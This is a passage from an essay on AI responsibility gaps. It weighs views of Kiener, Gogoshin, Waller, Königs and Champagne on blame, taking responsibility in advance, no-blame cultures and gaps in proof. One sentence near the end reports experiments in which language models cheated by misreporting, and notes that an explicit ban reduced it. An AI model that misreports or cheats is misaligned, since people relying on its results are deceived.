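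They are more cautious about criminal law because punishment expresses moral blame. For criminal liability, they look for recklessness or wilful ignorance in the people who release a system, and suggest that legislatures could also make it a crime to create certain unjustifiable risks, even if no harm follows. These are faults in people's own decisions, so courts can punish them without attributing a guilty mind to a machine.

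### Taking responsibility without being at fault

An organisation can also decide in advance who will answer for a system. In the earlier paper *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener assumes that gaps exist and asks whether people can close them through a speech act, by declaring that they take responsibility. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, explains that on Kiener's proposal people who do so become answerable, which may include a duty to apologise to the victims, follow up on their welfare and take steps to prevent a repetition. Only people who took part in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way.

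Other proposals differ on who may take responsibility and whether doing so is optional. Gogoshin reports that Champagne and Tonkens would let a high-ranking officer accept responsibility in advance for everything a military robot does, even if nothing but this agreement connects the officer to the harm. Goetze argues that computer professionals are morally obliged to take responsibility for what their systems do, even though they aren't otherwise responsible for it. *Responsibility beyond Control* distinguishes having a forward-looking responsibility from taking one on, and argues that people can take on responsibility for things still beyond their control. It also considers whether doing so goes beyond what morality requires, and whether someone can take on too much.

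The philosopher Bruce Waller, whom Gogoshin discusses, objects that no one can take moral responsibility in the sense that would justify blame. People can take charge of something, as a captain takes charge of a ship, but this doesn't make them deserve blame for whatever happens. This objection doesn't depend on Waller's general scepticism about moral responsibility. Suppose an officer signs a promise to bear the blame for a drone, and the drone then kills a family because of an unforeseeable fault. The signature doesn't make the officer a wrongdoer, so punishing the officer would be scapegoating.

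Taking responsibility is therefore only a substitute for blameworthiness. But it can make someone answerable, because a promise normally creates a duty to keep it. If a hospital director promises to explain every missed tumour to the patient affected and then refuses to meet one of them, the director has done wrong, even if no one was to blame for the error. The promise also gives the director a reason to keep good records and to ask the vendor difficult questions before the hospital uses the model.

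A promise to answer for an AI system's decisions is worth little if the person who makes it lacks the information to explain them. A director can't explain a decision if the vendor keeps its tests secret, and can't say what a model was for if managers concealed their reasons for buying it. A company might also choose someone too junior to get this information, or a chief executive who claims "full responsibility" but refuses to answer questions. Whoever makes the promise needs access to the records and the power to stop the system.

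### Could a gap be harmless?

All these proposals assume that responsibility gaps are worth preventing, which Königs doubts. Königs defines a gap as a case where no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and the system's autonomy is the reason. But an engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without considering the risks is plainly to blame if it injures someone, so Königs concludes that a gap can arise only if no one was careless or meant any harm.

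Many people fear that responsibility gaps would remove the incentive to be careful, since it would be unfair to blame anyone, punish them or make them pay. Königs replies that careless and malicious people could still be blamed, punished or made to pay, because there is never a gap in responsibility for their conduct, and that people who have already taken proper care don't need the threat.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that killing people in war when no one can be responsible for their deaths treats them "like vermin". Königs answers that people can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead or, better, doing everything possible to avoid killing civilians. Königs thinks that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, saving those lives would matter more than what the weapons symbolise.

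*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that lack of control doesn't always create a responsibility gap. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist may be responsible despite having no control of the car, because they knew the risk when they set out. The chapter allows that there may be a gap if no one could have foreseen the harm, but questions whether this would matter. One reason to hold people responsible is to prevent the harm from happening again. If a recruitment model ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to repair it without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do.

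Gogoshin is more critical of blame itself, because it can make people hide their mistakes. Waller's example is Toyota, which used to fire workers for errors on the assembly line, so workers covered up small problems until they became big ones. The company later welcomed reports of problems and looked for their causes in the production process, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. For AI, Gogoshin wants everyone with a legitimate stake in a system to control its use from the start. They would learn what the system does and how often it fails, and would agree to its use only if it was necessary and served the public interest. Gogoshin admits that "necessary" and "legitimate stakeholders" still need careful definition.

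The Toyota example supports a no-blame approach to honest mistakes but is less relevant to deliberate wrongdoing. At Volkswagen, junior engineers reported the problem, and a manager told them to carry on. A system that encouraged reports and never blamed anyone would have given that manager little reason to listen.

Champagne replies directly to Königs in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), arguing that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers no one. The dispute is mostly about words. Königs defines a gap without assuming that someone ought to be responsible, and says that if the definition did include this assumption, we should simply conclude that there are no gaps. The first of Matthias's Mars vehicles shows that the absence of a responsible person need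 not be troubling.

Champagne also argues that engineers cannot foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does, so if one murdered someone, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. This may be true of the robots Champagne imagines, whose choices have no causal link to their makers, but it isn't true of current models. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban on misreporting greatly reduced how often models cheated, and Højmark and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by giving it different documents to learn from.

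Champagne has a stronger point about evidence. We usually suspect a manufacturer of negligence because its product has malfunctioned. If no one can connect the malfunction to anything the manufacturer did, we have no basis for the accusation. Champagne concludes that it would be wrong to call the manufacturer negligent, but it may have been negligent even if we can't show it. This is a gap in proof, and Königs's argument doesn't show that such gaps are harmless. The threat of blame makes people careful only if they expect others to detect their carelessness. A vendor that expects its carelessness to be mistaken for bad luck has little more reason to test its model than one that could never be to blame.

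Repairing the model also depends on finding out what went wrong, and the patient would not learn from a repair or a ceremony whether the vendor had been careful. If the vendor says that no one could have known about the scanner, she needs to see the vendor's test results and emails to check this.
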